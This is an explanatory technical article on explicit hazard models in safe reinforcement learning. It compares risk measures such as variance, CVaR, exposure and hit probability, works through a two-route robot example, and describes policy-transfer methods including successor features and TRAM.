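# Explicit Hazard Models in Safe Reinforcement Learning

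## What a hazard model measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain outcomes. For example, a delivery robot must not run into people, and an insulin pump must not drive blood sugar too low. One way to judge the risk of such an agent is to measure how much its total reward varies from run to run. Another is to specify the bad event and estimate how likely it is, which requires an explicit hazard model.

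### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually formulate the problem as a Markov decision process. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every pair of current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect the next state. For example, where a skidding car goes next depends on its current position, speed and steering, not on the road it took to the icy patch.

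A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In the general form that Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use, it gives a probability for each action, and a fixed choice is the special case in which one action has probability 1. A single run of the policy yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted total:

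G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no fixed end. It also weights rewards as if every run had a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, an interpretation that is useful for hazards. At γ = 0.9, such a run lasts ten steps on average.

The starting state, the transitions and often the policy itself are random, so the same policy gives a different return G each time. Most algorithms maximise the mean return. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper, argues that many applications need control strategies that also account for the variance of the return, and that planning purely for the worst case is typically too restrictive. The variance is the mean squared distance of the return from its average, Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]. Another common measure is the conditional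 value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Over 1,000 runs at the 5 per cent level, it is the mean of the 50 lowest returns. Ghavamzadeh's tutorial, *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, lists criteria that combine the mean with either of these measures, such as E[G] − λVar(G), where λ sets the penalty per unit of variance.

Variance and CVaR are return statistics, meaning they are computed from the distribution of returns alone. This suits finance, where the harm is the money lost, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes limits on variance as particularly useful in financial applications. In a warehouse or a hospital, the reward and the harm are different quantities, so a return statistic reflects the harm only if someone has written it into the reward.

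### The event, the measure and the threshold

A hazard is an event or region in the domain that designers want the agent to avoid and that they define separately from the task reward. A hazard model combines a definition of the hazard with a way to estimate how likely or how near it is. To use the model to make decisions, designers have to specify the hazard, the measure of risk and the threshold.

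*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) defines the event concretely for a walking Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot counts as safe while its base stays at least 0.67 m above the ground, its body rolls by no more than 0.35 radians and pitches by no more than 0.5 radians, and the centre of pressure under its feet stays inside the area that the feet span. Any other state is unsafe. The measure might then be the probability that the robot leaves these limits at least once in a ten-second run, with a threshold of 1 per cent. Changing only the measure, to the average share of the ten seconds spent outside the limits, gives a different hazard model, which can approve different policies.

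A hazard event can involve either a failure set or a danger zone. A failure set contains the states in which the hazard has already occurred, such as when a car has hit a pedestrian or a tank has overflowed. A danger zone is a region where harm is possible or building up, but which the agent can still leave. It makes sense to measure how long an agent stays in a danger zone, but for a collision, only whether it happens.

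The idea of defining risk through such events, and not through the return, has a fairly clear origin in reinforcement learning. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), considered decision processes with fatal states, defined risk as the probability of entering one of them, and set this against the usual sense of the word, the variance of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, worked the definition out. For a policy π, a starting state s and a set F of error states, the risk is

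ρ(s) = Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t, given s₀ = s and policy π)

and the task is to find a policy with a good expected return whose risk stays below a threshold ω that the user chooses.

Geibel and Wysotzki observed that the probability of entering an error state can be written as a cumulative return. Suppose a second signal is 1 when the agent first enters an error state and 0 at every other time. The undiscounted sum of that signal over a run is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, so its average over runs is the probability of failure. Methods that estimate future reward can therefore also estimate this probability, without any change to the reward. Their algorithm weights the two estimates against each other and adapts the weight to search for a policy that meets the risk threshold and still performs well. They tested it on a small grid world and on the control of a feed tank with random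 inflows, upstream of a distillation column.

Geibel and Wysotzki, using a chemical plant as their example, objected to simply attaching a very large negative reward to an explosion because this hides the size of the risk. The designer gets a policy trained to avoid explosions but does not learn how probable an explosion remains. A plant operator or a regulator can debate a threshold ω of one in a thousand much more easily than whether the penalty should be 10,000 or 50,000.

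*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent must visit error states repeatedly to learn the risk function by trial and error. In that paper's tasks, the error states are car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. Repeated failures are easy to produce in a simulator, but on hardware, designers need recorded failures, a model of the dynamics or some other substitute.

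Not every definition separates the event from the reward. The same paper describes a 2008 proposal by Hans and colleagues, which defines a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a given value, and notes that this ties risk to reward again. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the field. Some authors tie it to randomness in the environment, others to error states, and others to cost functions or constraints. They asked researchers to describe explicitly and in detail the risks they model.

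### Four measures of risk

Once the hazardous event is defined, there are at least four common ways to measure it, and papers do not always make clear which one a safety claim refers to. Let H be the hazardous region, either a failure set or a danger zone.

**Expected accumulated cost.** The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a cost budget d to the ordinary process. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

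E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most methods for constrained processes use cumulative cost of this kind. They do so largely for convenience. Wachi and colleagues explain that the constraint has the same additive structure as the objective, so if both use the same discount factor, the value of "reward plus λ times cost" equals the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost, and much existing theory applies.

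A policy can satisfy a limit on average cumulative cost and still fail often. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below its battery's capacity. If the constraint limits only expected energy use, a policy can satisfy it and still strand the car on nearly half of its trips, as long as the other trips use little enough energy. The paper therefore distinguishes a probabilistic constraint, which limits the chance that the total cost exceeds the budget. A limit on average cost also doesn't distinguish frequent minor harm from rare serious harm. If a scrape has a cost of 1 and an injury has a cost of 100, an undiscounted budget of 1 per run permits either one scrape on every run or one injury in every hundred runs.

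**Exposure.** The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Exposure is the part of the occupancy that falls in the hazardous region, or equivalently

exposure = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ ∈ H) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Up to the factor 1 − γ this is the "state constraint" in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, and it is also a special case of accumulated cost, with a cost of 1 for each step inside H. Its merit is that the number has a scale. An exposure of 0.2 means a fifth of the agent's discounted time, whatever the discount factor.

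**Hit probability.** This is the measure of Geibel and Wysotzki, usually taken over a run of fixed length T:

Pr(sₜ ∈ H for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ

Control engineers call the requirement a joint chance constraint. It is hard to optimise directly, because it is not a sum over steps in the original states: a visit to the zone at step 30 changes nothing if the agent has already been there at step 12. Most work therefore goes through an upper bound, which Wachi and colleagues prove in three lines. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so

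Pr(sₜ ∈ H for some t) ≤ E[ number of steps in H ]

A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 thus keeps the hit probability below 0.01 as well. The converse is false, and the expected number can be much larger than the hit probability. For example, one policy might enter the unsafe zone for a single step in half of its runs, while another stays out in 99 runs of 100 but spends 50 steps inside in the remaining one. Both average half an unsafe step per run, but the first has a hit probability of 0.5 and the second has one of 0.01.

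Discounting weakens the bound further, by an amount that Mestres and colleagues calculate. In effect they require the discounted average share of unsafe steps to be no more than δ/(T + 1), which without discounting guarantees a hit probability of at most δ. With discounting the guarantee loosens to δ × κ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over the steps k = 0 to T. The loss vanishes as γ approaches 1, as they note, but in long runs γ has to be very close to 1 to keep the loss small. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, or 500 in all. For a run of that length, κ is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999, so a target of 1 per cent becomes a guarantee of 1.3 per cent. At γ = 0.99, κ is about 30 and the guarantee is about 30 per cent. The actual risk may be far lower, and Mestres and colleagues say that their probabilistic guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieve. Tightening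 the constraint by the factor κ restores the original guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

In their experiments they still trained on accumulated cost, because the binary signal tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal is too sparse, since each run yields only a single yes or no. This partly explains why so much of the literature optimises accumulated cost even when the main concern is whether the robot falls.

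**Never.** The strictest demand is that the event has probability zero:

Pr(sₜ ∉ H for all t) = 1

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out three constraints that must hold with probability 1, even during training: a limit on the accumulated cost of every run, avoidance of a set of unsafe states, and a limit on the cost of each step. It gives planetary exploration and healthcare as settings for the last. A limit on the whole run can become a limit on each step if the state includes the remaining allowance. The agent then only has to check that its next step does not exceed that allowance. For example, without discounting, a car that started with 40 kWh and has used 15 may use at most 25 more.

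Wachi and colleagues note that the probability-one formulations usually bring more safety but less reward. If the disturbances have no upper bound, as when a wind model allows a gust of any strength with some tiny probability, there may be no policy that satisfies these formulations. Designers then have to either assume a bound, in which case the guarantee holds only if the assumption does, or accept a small δ.

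### Two routes

A small example shows how much these numbers can differ. A robot with discount factor 0.9 can reach its goal in two ways. Route A always returns 10 but takes the robot through a danger zone at steps 2 and 3, counting from step 0. Route B avoids the zone and returns 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

Suppose the designers score each route by its mean return minus half the variance. Route A has no variance and scores 10. Route B scores 9 − ½ × 4 = 7. The risk-averse score puts Route A first, and by a wider margin than the plain averages do. CVaR also puts Route A first at every level, because the average of the worst outcomes can never exceed the overall average. Route B therefore gets at most 9, while every outcome of Route A is 10. Changing λ or the CVaR level cannot correct the ranking, because the zone does not affect the returns. Geibel and Wysotzki made the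 same point with a policy whose return has zero variance, so a method based on the variability of the return cannot detect the danger.

The formal scheme of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues would also miss Route A. They define a "risk factor" as an undesirable outcome that designers specify from outside, but their definition also requires either that the same action could have led to a higher-utility outcome or that the agent has not yet explored a low-utility transition. Route A is deterministic and yields high utility, so it meets neither condition unless somebody lowers the utility of the zone by hand.

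The hazard measures do pick it up. The exposure of Route A is

0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³) = 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.729) = 0.154

and its hit probability is 1. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. Recall that discounting amounts to a run that breaks off with probability 0.1 after each step. Exposure is the chance that the robot is inside the zone at the moment of the break: 0.081 for a break at step 2 plus 0.0729 for a break at step 3. It is a share of time, and Route A spends most of its discounted time elsewhere. Hit probability asks whether the robot is ever inside, and on Route A it always is.

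Exposure also depends on when the visit happens and how long it lasts. If the robot crossed the same zone at steps 20 and 21, the exposure would drop to 0.023, even though the robot would be just as certain to enter the zone. If, on a Route C, the robot entered the zone in only 19 runs out of 100, again at step 2, but then never left, its exposure would be 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154, the same as for Route A.

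| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, 1 per step in the zone | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Exposure | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Hit probability | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Never enters the zone | no | yes | no |

Exposure is a sensible measure if the zone is a room with bad air, where the harm grows with each minute. Routes A and C are then about equally bad, provided it is acceptable to count early minutes more than late ones. If the zone is a ledge with a drop behind it, Route A is much worse than Route C.

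It might seem that the gap closes once the event is a true failure that ends the run, since the robot can then no longer linger. It narrows, but discounting keeps it open. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that in this case the expected discounted cost, with a cost of 1 on failure, equals

(1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ Pr(the run has failed by step h)

which is the probability of failure before a random break. If Route A led off a cliff at step 2, the formula would give 0.81 for a certain fall. For a certain fall at step 50 it would give 0.005. This is why Geibel discounted the value of a policy but left its risk undiscounted, and why Geibel and Wysotzki warned that discounted risk underestimates the true one. Where the run really may end at any moment for some unrelated reason, the discounted figure is the right one. Usually γ is there to help the learning algorithm,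 and then a small discounted risk may only mean that the accident comes late.

### Three uses

Designers can use a hazard model while the agent learns, while it acts, or when they choose which policy to run. Xu and colleagues distinguish the first two stages with the example of a self-driving car, which should not crash as it explores during training and must still respect its safety constraints after release.

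**A penalty in learning.** Designers either subtract the hazard cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward, or impose a constraint and let the algorithm find the weight. Mestres and colleagues compared the two methods on a humanoid that learned to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 m. With the right weight, ordinary training with a penalty matched their constrained method in both safety and performance, but that weight depended heavily on the task and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. On a drone that had to dodge obstacles, raising the penalties made ordinary training unstable. They concede that more careful tuning might have made ordinary training safer, so the comparison is evidence that the constrained method is more convenient, more than that penalties are limited in what they can achieve.

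**A safety filter on actions.** A filter sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. A single number per policy is too coarse for this, because the filter needs an estimate for the present state and the proposed action. One common source is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates future failure from both. At the fork between the routes, an accurate critic would give the turn towards Route A a hit probability of 1, and the filter would block it. The threshold must be set carefully because small risks accumulate. If the filter allows an independent 1 per cent chance of failure at every step, and every step carries that risk, a run of 500 steps will fail more than 99 per cent of the time. Mestres and colleagues add that a filter can guarantee the safety of the system as it runs, but does not by itself find the policy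 that performs best under the constraint.

**A criterion for choosing among policies.** At deployment time, when the agent acts in its real or test setting after training, designers may have several source policies that are already trained and frozen. They can estimate the hazard for each, discard those above the threshold and run the best of the rest without further training. Which policies pass depends on the hazard measure. A limit of 0.2 on hit probability excludes Route A but allows Route B and, just barely, Route C. With a limit of 0.2 on exposure, all three pass, and Route A has a higher average return than Route B. Designers who prefer a trade-off to a hard limit can subtract a weight times the exposure from the average return, or use a barrier function that rises steeply as the exposure nears its limit. With a fixed weight, Route B scores higher than Route A only if the weight is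 above about 6.5. At a weight of 5, Route A scores 9.23 and Route B scores 9, so the robot would still take Route A and drive through the zone every time.

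## Risk read from the spread of returns

The two-route example is a hard case for return statistics because the danger zone has no effect on the reward. In many tasks, though, an accident does lower the reward, since a crashed drone delivers nothing. Suppose that a crash happens in 1 run out of 100 and lowers the return by 100. The average return falls by only 1, but the variance rises by 99. An agent that subtracts a tenth of the variance from its average treats the risk of a crash as a loss of about 11, without needing a definition of a crash. It would also avoid dangers that its designers never thought of, if those dangers make the return erratic. This is an advantage over a hazard model, which covers only the events that somebody has defined.

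### Successor features and policy reuse

The approach is most attractive when designers have a library of trained policies and want to reuse them on a new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this when the environment stays the same and only the reward changes. They write the reward for each transition as a weighted sum:

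r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of features, such as whether the robot has just delivered a parcel or is standing on a wet floor, and w is the list of prices that the current task puts on them. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of those features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

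Since the prices stay constant during a run, they factor out of the sum, and the expected return is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

An agent can learn ψ with the same methods that estimate future reward, treating each feature as a reward. When w changes, the agent multiplies the stored ψ by the new w to get the new expected return without further training.

If a feature is 1 inside a danger zone and 0 elsewhere, its successor feature is the exposure divided by 1 − γ. With the task reward as the first feature and the zone as the second, the successor features at the fork are (10, 1.54) for Route A and (9, 0) for Route B.

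Generalised policy improvement is the rule that combines the library. In each state, the agent considers every action and computes what each stored policy would earn after that action under the new prices. It then takes the action with the highest figure:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The agent repeats this in the next state, so it can follow one stored policy through the first room and another through the second. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, and strictly better if no single stored policy is best everywhere. If each value is off by at most ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε at γ = 0.9.

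### Adding variance to the score

Nothing in this rule discourages a gamble with a good average. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, therefore replaced the expected return with the entropic utility, a standard measure from finance:

U(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var(G)

A negative β makes the agent averse to variance. If the agent also stores the covariance matrix Σ of the feature totals, the approximate score for any new set of prices is

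ψ · w + (β/2) wᵀΣw

so re-evaluation is still immediate. The guarantee for combined policies carries over to this utility, but only if the agent takes account of risk when it evaluates the stored policies. Gimelfarb and colleagues show this on a five-by-five grid with two kinds of trap. They trained one risk-averse policy with both traps priced at 20 and another with both free, then posed a task in which only the first kind carried a cost. With risk-averse evaluation, the agent stitched the two policies into the best risk-averse route. With plain averages it did not, although both source policies were risk-averse.

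The guarantee applies to the exact utility, which the variance formula can approximate poorly. With β = −2, a 5 per cent chance of losing 2 has an exact utility of −0.65, but the formula gives −0.29. The formula can also give a probable loss a lower value than a certain one. With the same β, a 75 per cent chance of losing 2 gets −2.25, while a certain loss of 2 gets −2 because it has no variance.

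In their first experiment, an agent collected objects in a grid of four rooms over 128 tasks. The objects' reward values changed with each task. Some cells held traps that sprang with probability 0.05 per step, which brought a penalty of 2 and ended the run. The variance-averse agent earned less reward than the risk-neutral one, but it failed less often as the tasks went on, while the risk-neutral agent failed slightly more often. When the researchers moved β from 0 to −4, total reward fell by about 25 per cent. It fell by about 75 per cent over the same range with a rival method that also penalised volatility but drew on one old policy per run.

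The second experiment used a simulated two-joint arm that had to hold its tip near a target. The arm trained on four targets and was tested on eight new ones. A small circle surrounded half of all the targets, and inside it a failure happened with probability 0.035 per step and carried a penalty of 3. The variance-averse arm learned to hover at the edge of these circles, even around targets it had never trained on, and failed considerably less often than the risk-neutral arm. But at equal β it failed somewhat more often than a rival that used one network for all targets, until β reached −4, where the two failed equally often. A raw count of failures can make a less capable method look safer. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that the rival failed less partly because it could not find some of the targets and so stayed away from the danger around them.

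Both experiments depend on the designers having already defined the failure as a feature in φ and given it a penalty, 2 in the rooms and 3 for the arm. The variance term changed how heavily that penalty counted. For the arm, the reward per step is 1 − 4δ, where δ is the distance to the target. Staying at the edge of a circle of radius 0.06 thus loses 0.24 per step, while going in loses 3 × 0.035 = 0.105 on average, so a risk-neutral arm goes in. The variance of the penalty is about 0.30 per step, which at β = −2 raises the apparent loss from going in to 0.41 and keeps the arm out. By the same rough calculation, a risk-neutral arm would also stay out if the penalty were 7 instead of 3.

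A hazard that is not in the feature list is harder to handle. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees can extend to tasks whose rewards the features cannot express, but such guarantees may be too loose to help. In the discounted version of the bound that Gimelfarb and colleagues prove, the shortfall from the best policy can reach 2δᵣ/(1 − γ), where δᵣ is the largest difference in reward between the new task and the nearest old one. For a new hazard with a penalty of 3 and γ = 0.9, that is 60, while the arm's discounted returns span only about 40.

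### Learning the whole distribution

Variance counts unusually high returns as risk, along with unusually low ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures only the worst returns, but Gimelfarb and colleagues noted that it would be difficult to build into their scheme. Later navigation work estimates CVaR by learning the full distribution of returns. An implicit quantile network takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and estimates the value that the return will fall below in that fraction of runs. The average of these estimates over all τ is the expected return, and the average over τ below 0.25 is the CVaR at the 25 per cent level. An operator can therefore make the agent more or less cautious while it runs by changing this cutoff, without retraining it.

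How to set the CVaR level is an open question. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two adaptive rules from earlier work. One, designed for tiny drones, forecasts uncertainty from the variance in the lower tail of the predicted returns and uses that forecast to adjust the level. The other, designed for unmanned boats, makes the agent more cautious as the nearest obstacle gets closer. The boat rule already contains a simple hazard model, because the distance to an obstacle is a measure of danger that does not come from the return.

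Zhang and colleagues object that sensors may miss a danger, such as a current under the surface, and that any fixed rule for setting the CVaR level from a signal is a guess. They instead give each quantile its own weight. During training, the agent chooses actions using randomly drawn weights that gradually move towards equal weights. On the boat task, they are about nine-tenths of the way there by step 50,000. At deployment, the agent scores each action under the least favourable weights within a set distance ρ of equal weights, and takes the action with the best score. These weights grow exponentially as the predicted return falls, so bad outcomes count for more, but every part of the distribution still counts.

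They tested the method in simulation, with 150 layouts at each level of difficulty for the boat. These are the results on the hardest level, with eight vortices and ten obstacles:

| Rule at deployment | Success, standard training | Success, varied weights in training | Collisions, varied weights in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 25% | 17.3% | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 43.3% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
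| CVaR, worst 75% | 67.3% | 81.3% | 18.0% |
| Plain average | 73.3% | 82.7% | 18.0% |
| Level set by obstacle distance | 74.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Level set by tail variance | 65.3% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Least favourable weights | not tested | 86.7% | 13.3% |

In the first row of the table, the setting that should be the most cautious led to collisions in nine runs out of ten. Zhang and colleagues explain that this setting discards three-quarters of the distribution. They also count leaving the permitted area as a collision, so the table doesn't show how many boats hit something. Either way, pessimism about the return did not amount to caution about obstacles. A low return can have many causes, and an agent that tries to avoid all of them equally may steer away from the wrong one.

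The new deployment rule does modestly better than the plain average of the same network, with 130 successes in 150 runs against 124. The rule is also much closer to the plain average than its description suggests. For small ρ, the score is roughly the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations, so the boat's ρ of 0.005 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation and an indoor drone's 0.0001 subtracts about a seventieth. Most of the improvement over standard training already appears under the plain average, so it probably comes more from better exploration than from better handling of risk.

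On the drone task, the new method succeeded in 84.3 per cent of runs and collided in 7.0 per cent. Standard training with a CVaR level of 50 per cent succeeded less often, in 70.2 per cent of runs, but also collided slightly less often, in 6.2 per cent. The new training combined with the obstacle-distance rule had the lowest collision rate, 5.2 per cent, and succeeded in 75.7 per cent of runs. The evidence for the rule is mixed, however, because standard training with the same rule resulted in collisions in 8.0 per cent of runs.

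### Tail measures on a separate cost

A tail measure can be applied to an explicit hazard instead of the return. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train one network for the distribution of future reward and another, the cost critic, for the distribution of future safety cost. Because high cost is bad, they average the upper quantiles of the cost, from a fraction η up to 1. This average includes harm that is certain to occur, which the spread of returns misses. Route A has a cost of 1.54 in every run, so every quantile of its cost is 1.54.

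The method addresses the gap between a simulator and the real world. An encoder network estimates the hidden properties of the current environment, such as friction or mass, from recent experience. At each step, the agent checks the upper-tail cost of its proposed action against the cost budget. If the cost is too high, a few small corrections push the action towards lower cost, and the agent then moves a fraction η of the way to the corrected action. The encoder's estimate is poor early on, so η starts high and is lowered as data accumulate. In the experiments, η levelled off at about 0.25. At that value the agent moves only a quarter of the way, so the upper-tail cost of the action it executes may still exceed the budget.

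In a navigation benchmark with a cost budget of 10, the agent incurs cost when it hits obstacles, pushes objects or enters marked zones. In a driving task with a budget of 20, the cost is the closing speed divided by the gap, for the car in front or the car behind, whichever is higher. A car that closes at 5 m/s on another 25 m ahead has a cost of 0.2 per second, meaning they will collide in five seconds if nobody reacts.

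Han and Feng simulated deployment with altered physics in 64 new environments. On the navigation task, ordinary training gave a reward of 91 and a cost of 29.6, almost three times the budget. Their full method gave a reward of 50 and a cost of 8.9, just under the budget. A competing method that builds pessimism into training had a reward of 43 and a cost of 11.2. Without the adjustable tail measure, Han and Feng's method had a cost of 10.1, just over the budget, so most of the reduction came from the other parts of the system. On the driving task, both their full method and the pessimistic one stayed within the budget, with costs of 16.8 and 18.5.

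The accompanying safety theorem assumes that the real environment falls within the range of the training simulations, that cost varies smoothly with the hidden properties, and that the policy was safe in simulation. Some tests went beyond the training range, with tyre friction as low as 0.3 of its default against a training minimum of 0.5. The results there are encouraging, but the proof does not cover them. The constraint limits only the expected cost.

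### Putting the penalty in the reward

The two-route example is unfair to return statistics because it omits a penalty for the danger zone, which any sensible designer would include. With that penalty, the return would contain the missing information. If each step in the zone incurs a penalty p, Route A's average return falls to 10 − 1.539p, which is lower than Route B's once p exceeds 0.65.

To set that penalty, however, the designer has to define where the zone is and what counts as being in it, and a hazard model starts from the same definition. The penalty's size is also hard to choose in isolation, because the figure of 0.65 depends on the one-point difference between the routes and on when the robot crosses the zone. If it crossed at steps 20 and 21 instead of 2 and 3, discounting would shrink the penalty so much that p would have to exceed 4.3.

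Aversion to variance can make the problem worse. If the score is the mean minus half the variance, Route B scores 7 points, and the robot takes it only when the penalty p exceeds 1.95. The risk-averse robot therefore needs a penalty three times as large as the risk-neutral robot does to avoid the same danger. It is put off by the varying returns on the safe route, which may come only from traffic in the corridor.

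How much work it takes to change a hazard's penalty or location depends on what the agent has stored. With an ordinary value function, a new penalty requires evaluating the policies again or retraining them. With successor features, it requires only multiplying the stored hazard total by the new penalty. At a penalty of p = 2, Route A scores 6.92 and Route B still scores 9. But if the hazard zone moves, the stored total of 1.54 still refers to the old zone, and changing the penalty cannot correct it. Designers could prepare for this by giving each floor cell its own feature (169 in the four-room grid) and penalizing any set of cells later. This works only if they know before training that the future hazard will be a place rather than a speed, a load or a person who walks in.

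## A danger zone announced after training

Often nobody knows before training what the hazard will be, or even whether it will be a location. For example, a warehouse may already have a dozen trained delivery policies when a leak leaves part of an aisle wet. The operators can mark the wet area on a map within minutes, but they may not have time to train a new policy.

*CAT* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep using the old policies in this situation. These source policies stay frozen, and they need not have been trained with any risk in mind. The new task may have a different reward, but the robot's dynamics must stay the same. When the hazard map arrives, a short calculation gives each source policy a penalty, and the agent uses these penalties to decide which policy to follow. The method was first called caution-aware transfer, then renamed TRAM in a later revision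 that added tests on a simulated mobile robot.

They raise three objections to return variance as the measure of risk. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, as it was for Route A, so a variance penalty has no effect. Variance also cannot express many requests designers make at deployment, such as "stay out of this area" or "stay close to the way an expert drives". Finally, risk-aware successor features, the existing method for reusing policies with variance, requires source policies that have already learned to avoid variance, but the eventual danger may be unknown when they are trained.

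A small grid example illustrates the last objection. An agent has to reach a goal cell without entering a grey danger block, and two variance-averse source policies do this well on their own tasks. When the new task adds a second grey area, the combined policy sets off in the opposite direction and fails in 80 per cent of runs. Risk-neutral transfer fails in only about 15 per cent, when the agent walks along the edge of a block and randomly slips inside. Chehade and colleagues suggest that variance-averse training produces conservative policies, while risk-neutral training produces a more varied library. The example shows that cautious source policies don't always combine into a cautious policy, though one chosen layout can't show how often this happens.

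### Risk as a function of occupancy

TRAM computes risk from a policy's occupancy, its discounted share of time in each state and action. The idea comes from *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020), which defines the "caution" of a policy as a function of its long-term occupancy. That paper starts from a linear programme in which the designer chooses the occupancy μ directly and derives the policy afterwards. With a risk penalty ρ and a weight c, the aim is to maximise

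Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) − c ρ(μ)

Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can only be somewhere if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. The programme therefore requires, for every state s,

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states, P is the transition function and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The best policy follows from the best occupancy: the probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent there. If ρ is convex, the whole problem is convex, so a solver that finds a local optimum has found the global one. TRAM uses the same kind of risk measure but skips this optimisation at deployment. It only evaluates ρ for policies that already exist.

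Chehade and colleagues give three examples of ρ. The one closest to a hazard map is the log barrier:

ρ = −log(δ − exposure)

The tolerance δ is the largest share of discounted time that the designers allow the agent to spend in the danger zone. The penalty rises slowly while exposure is far below δ and grows without limit as exposure approaches δ.

Another option is to measure how far the policy strays from a reference policy that the designers trust, such as a human expert's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancies:

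ρ = Σ μ(s, a) log( μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) )

It is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and infinite if the source ever goes where the reference never does. The measure suits designers who can't list the hazards but can identify good behaviour, and TRAM's text-generation test uses a version of it. But it penalises every departure from the reference, including detours that are safer than the expert's route.

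The remaining example is local volatility, the variance of the reward in a single step:

ρ = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)² − (Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a))²

For random rewards, the first term uses the average of the squared reward. Unlike the variance of the return, local volatility can be positive in a deterministic environment, because rewards can differ from one step to the next even when every run is the same. But it depends only on the reward, so it can't reflect a danger zone that the reward leaves out. It can also be high because the agent reaches its goal. In the grid experiments, an ordinary cell has a reward of 0.3, a danger cell −0.8 and the goal 10. A policy that spends nine-tenths of its time in ordinary cells and a tenth in danger cells has a volatility of 0.09 × 1.1² = 0.11. If it spends that tenth at the goal instead, the volatility is 0.09 × 9.7² = 8.5, which makes it nearly 80 times riskier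 by this measure. The log barrier avoids this problem because it ignores the reward.

### How TRAM chooses an action

At deployment, the designers supply the new reward, the hazard map, the tolerance δ and the weight c. The program estimates the risk ρⱼ of each source policy j once, discards sources that exceed the tolerance and stores the rest. Then, in each state s, it computes a score for every remaining source and every available action:

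score(j, a) = Qⱼ(s, a) − c ρⱼ

Here Qⱼ(s, a) is the expected return of source j on the new task, as in generalised policy improvement, and the two rules are the same when c = 0. In each state, the agent takes the action from the highest-scoring source–action pair.

Each source policy's penalty is the same for every state and action, so it can affect which source is selected but not which action that source prefers. The penalty has no effect when the library contains only one source or when all its sources are equally risky.

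In the two-route example, let each route be a source, and let the designers set the tolerance at 0.2. Route A has an exposure of 0.154 and Route B an exposure of 0, so with natural logarithms the barrier risks are

Route A: −log(0.2 − 0.154) = 3.08

Route B: −log(0.2) = 1.61

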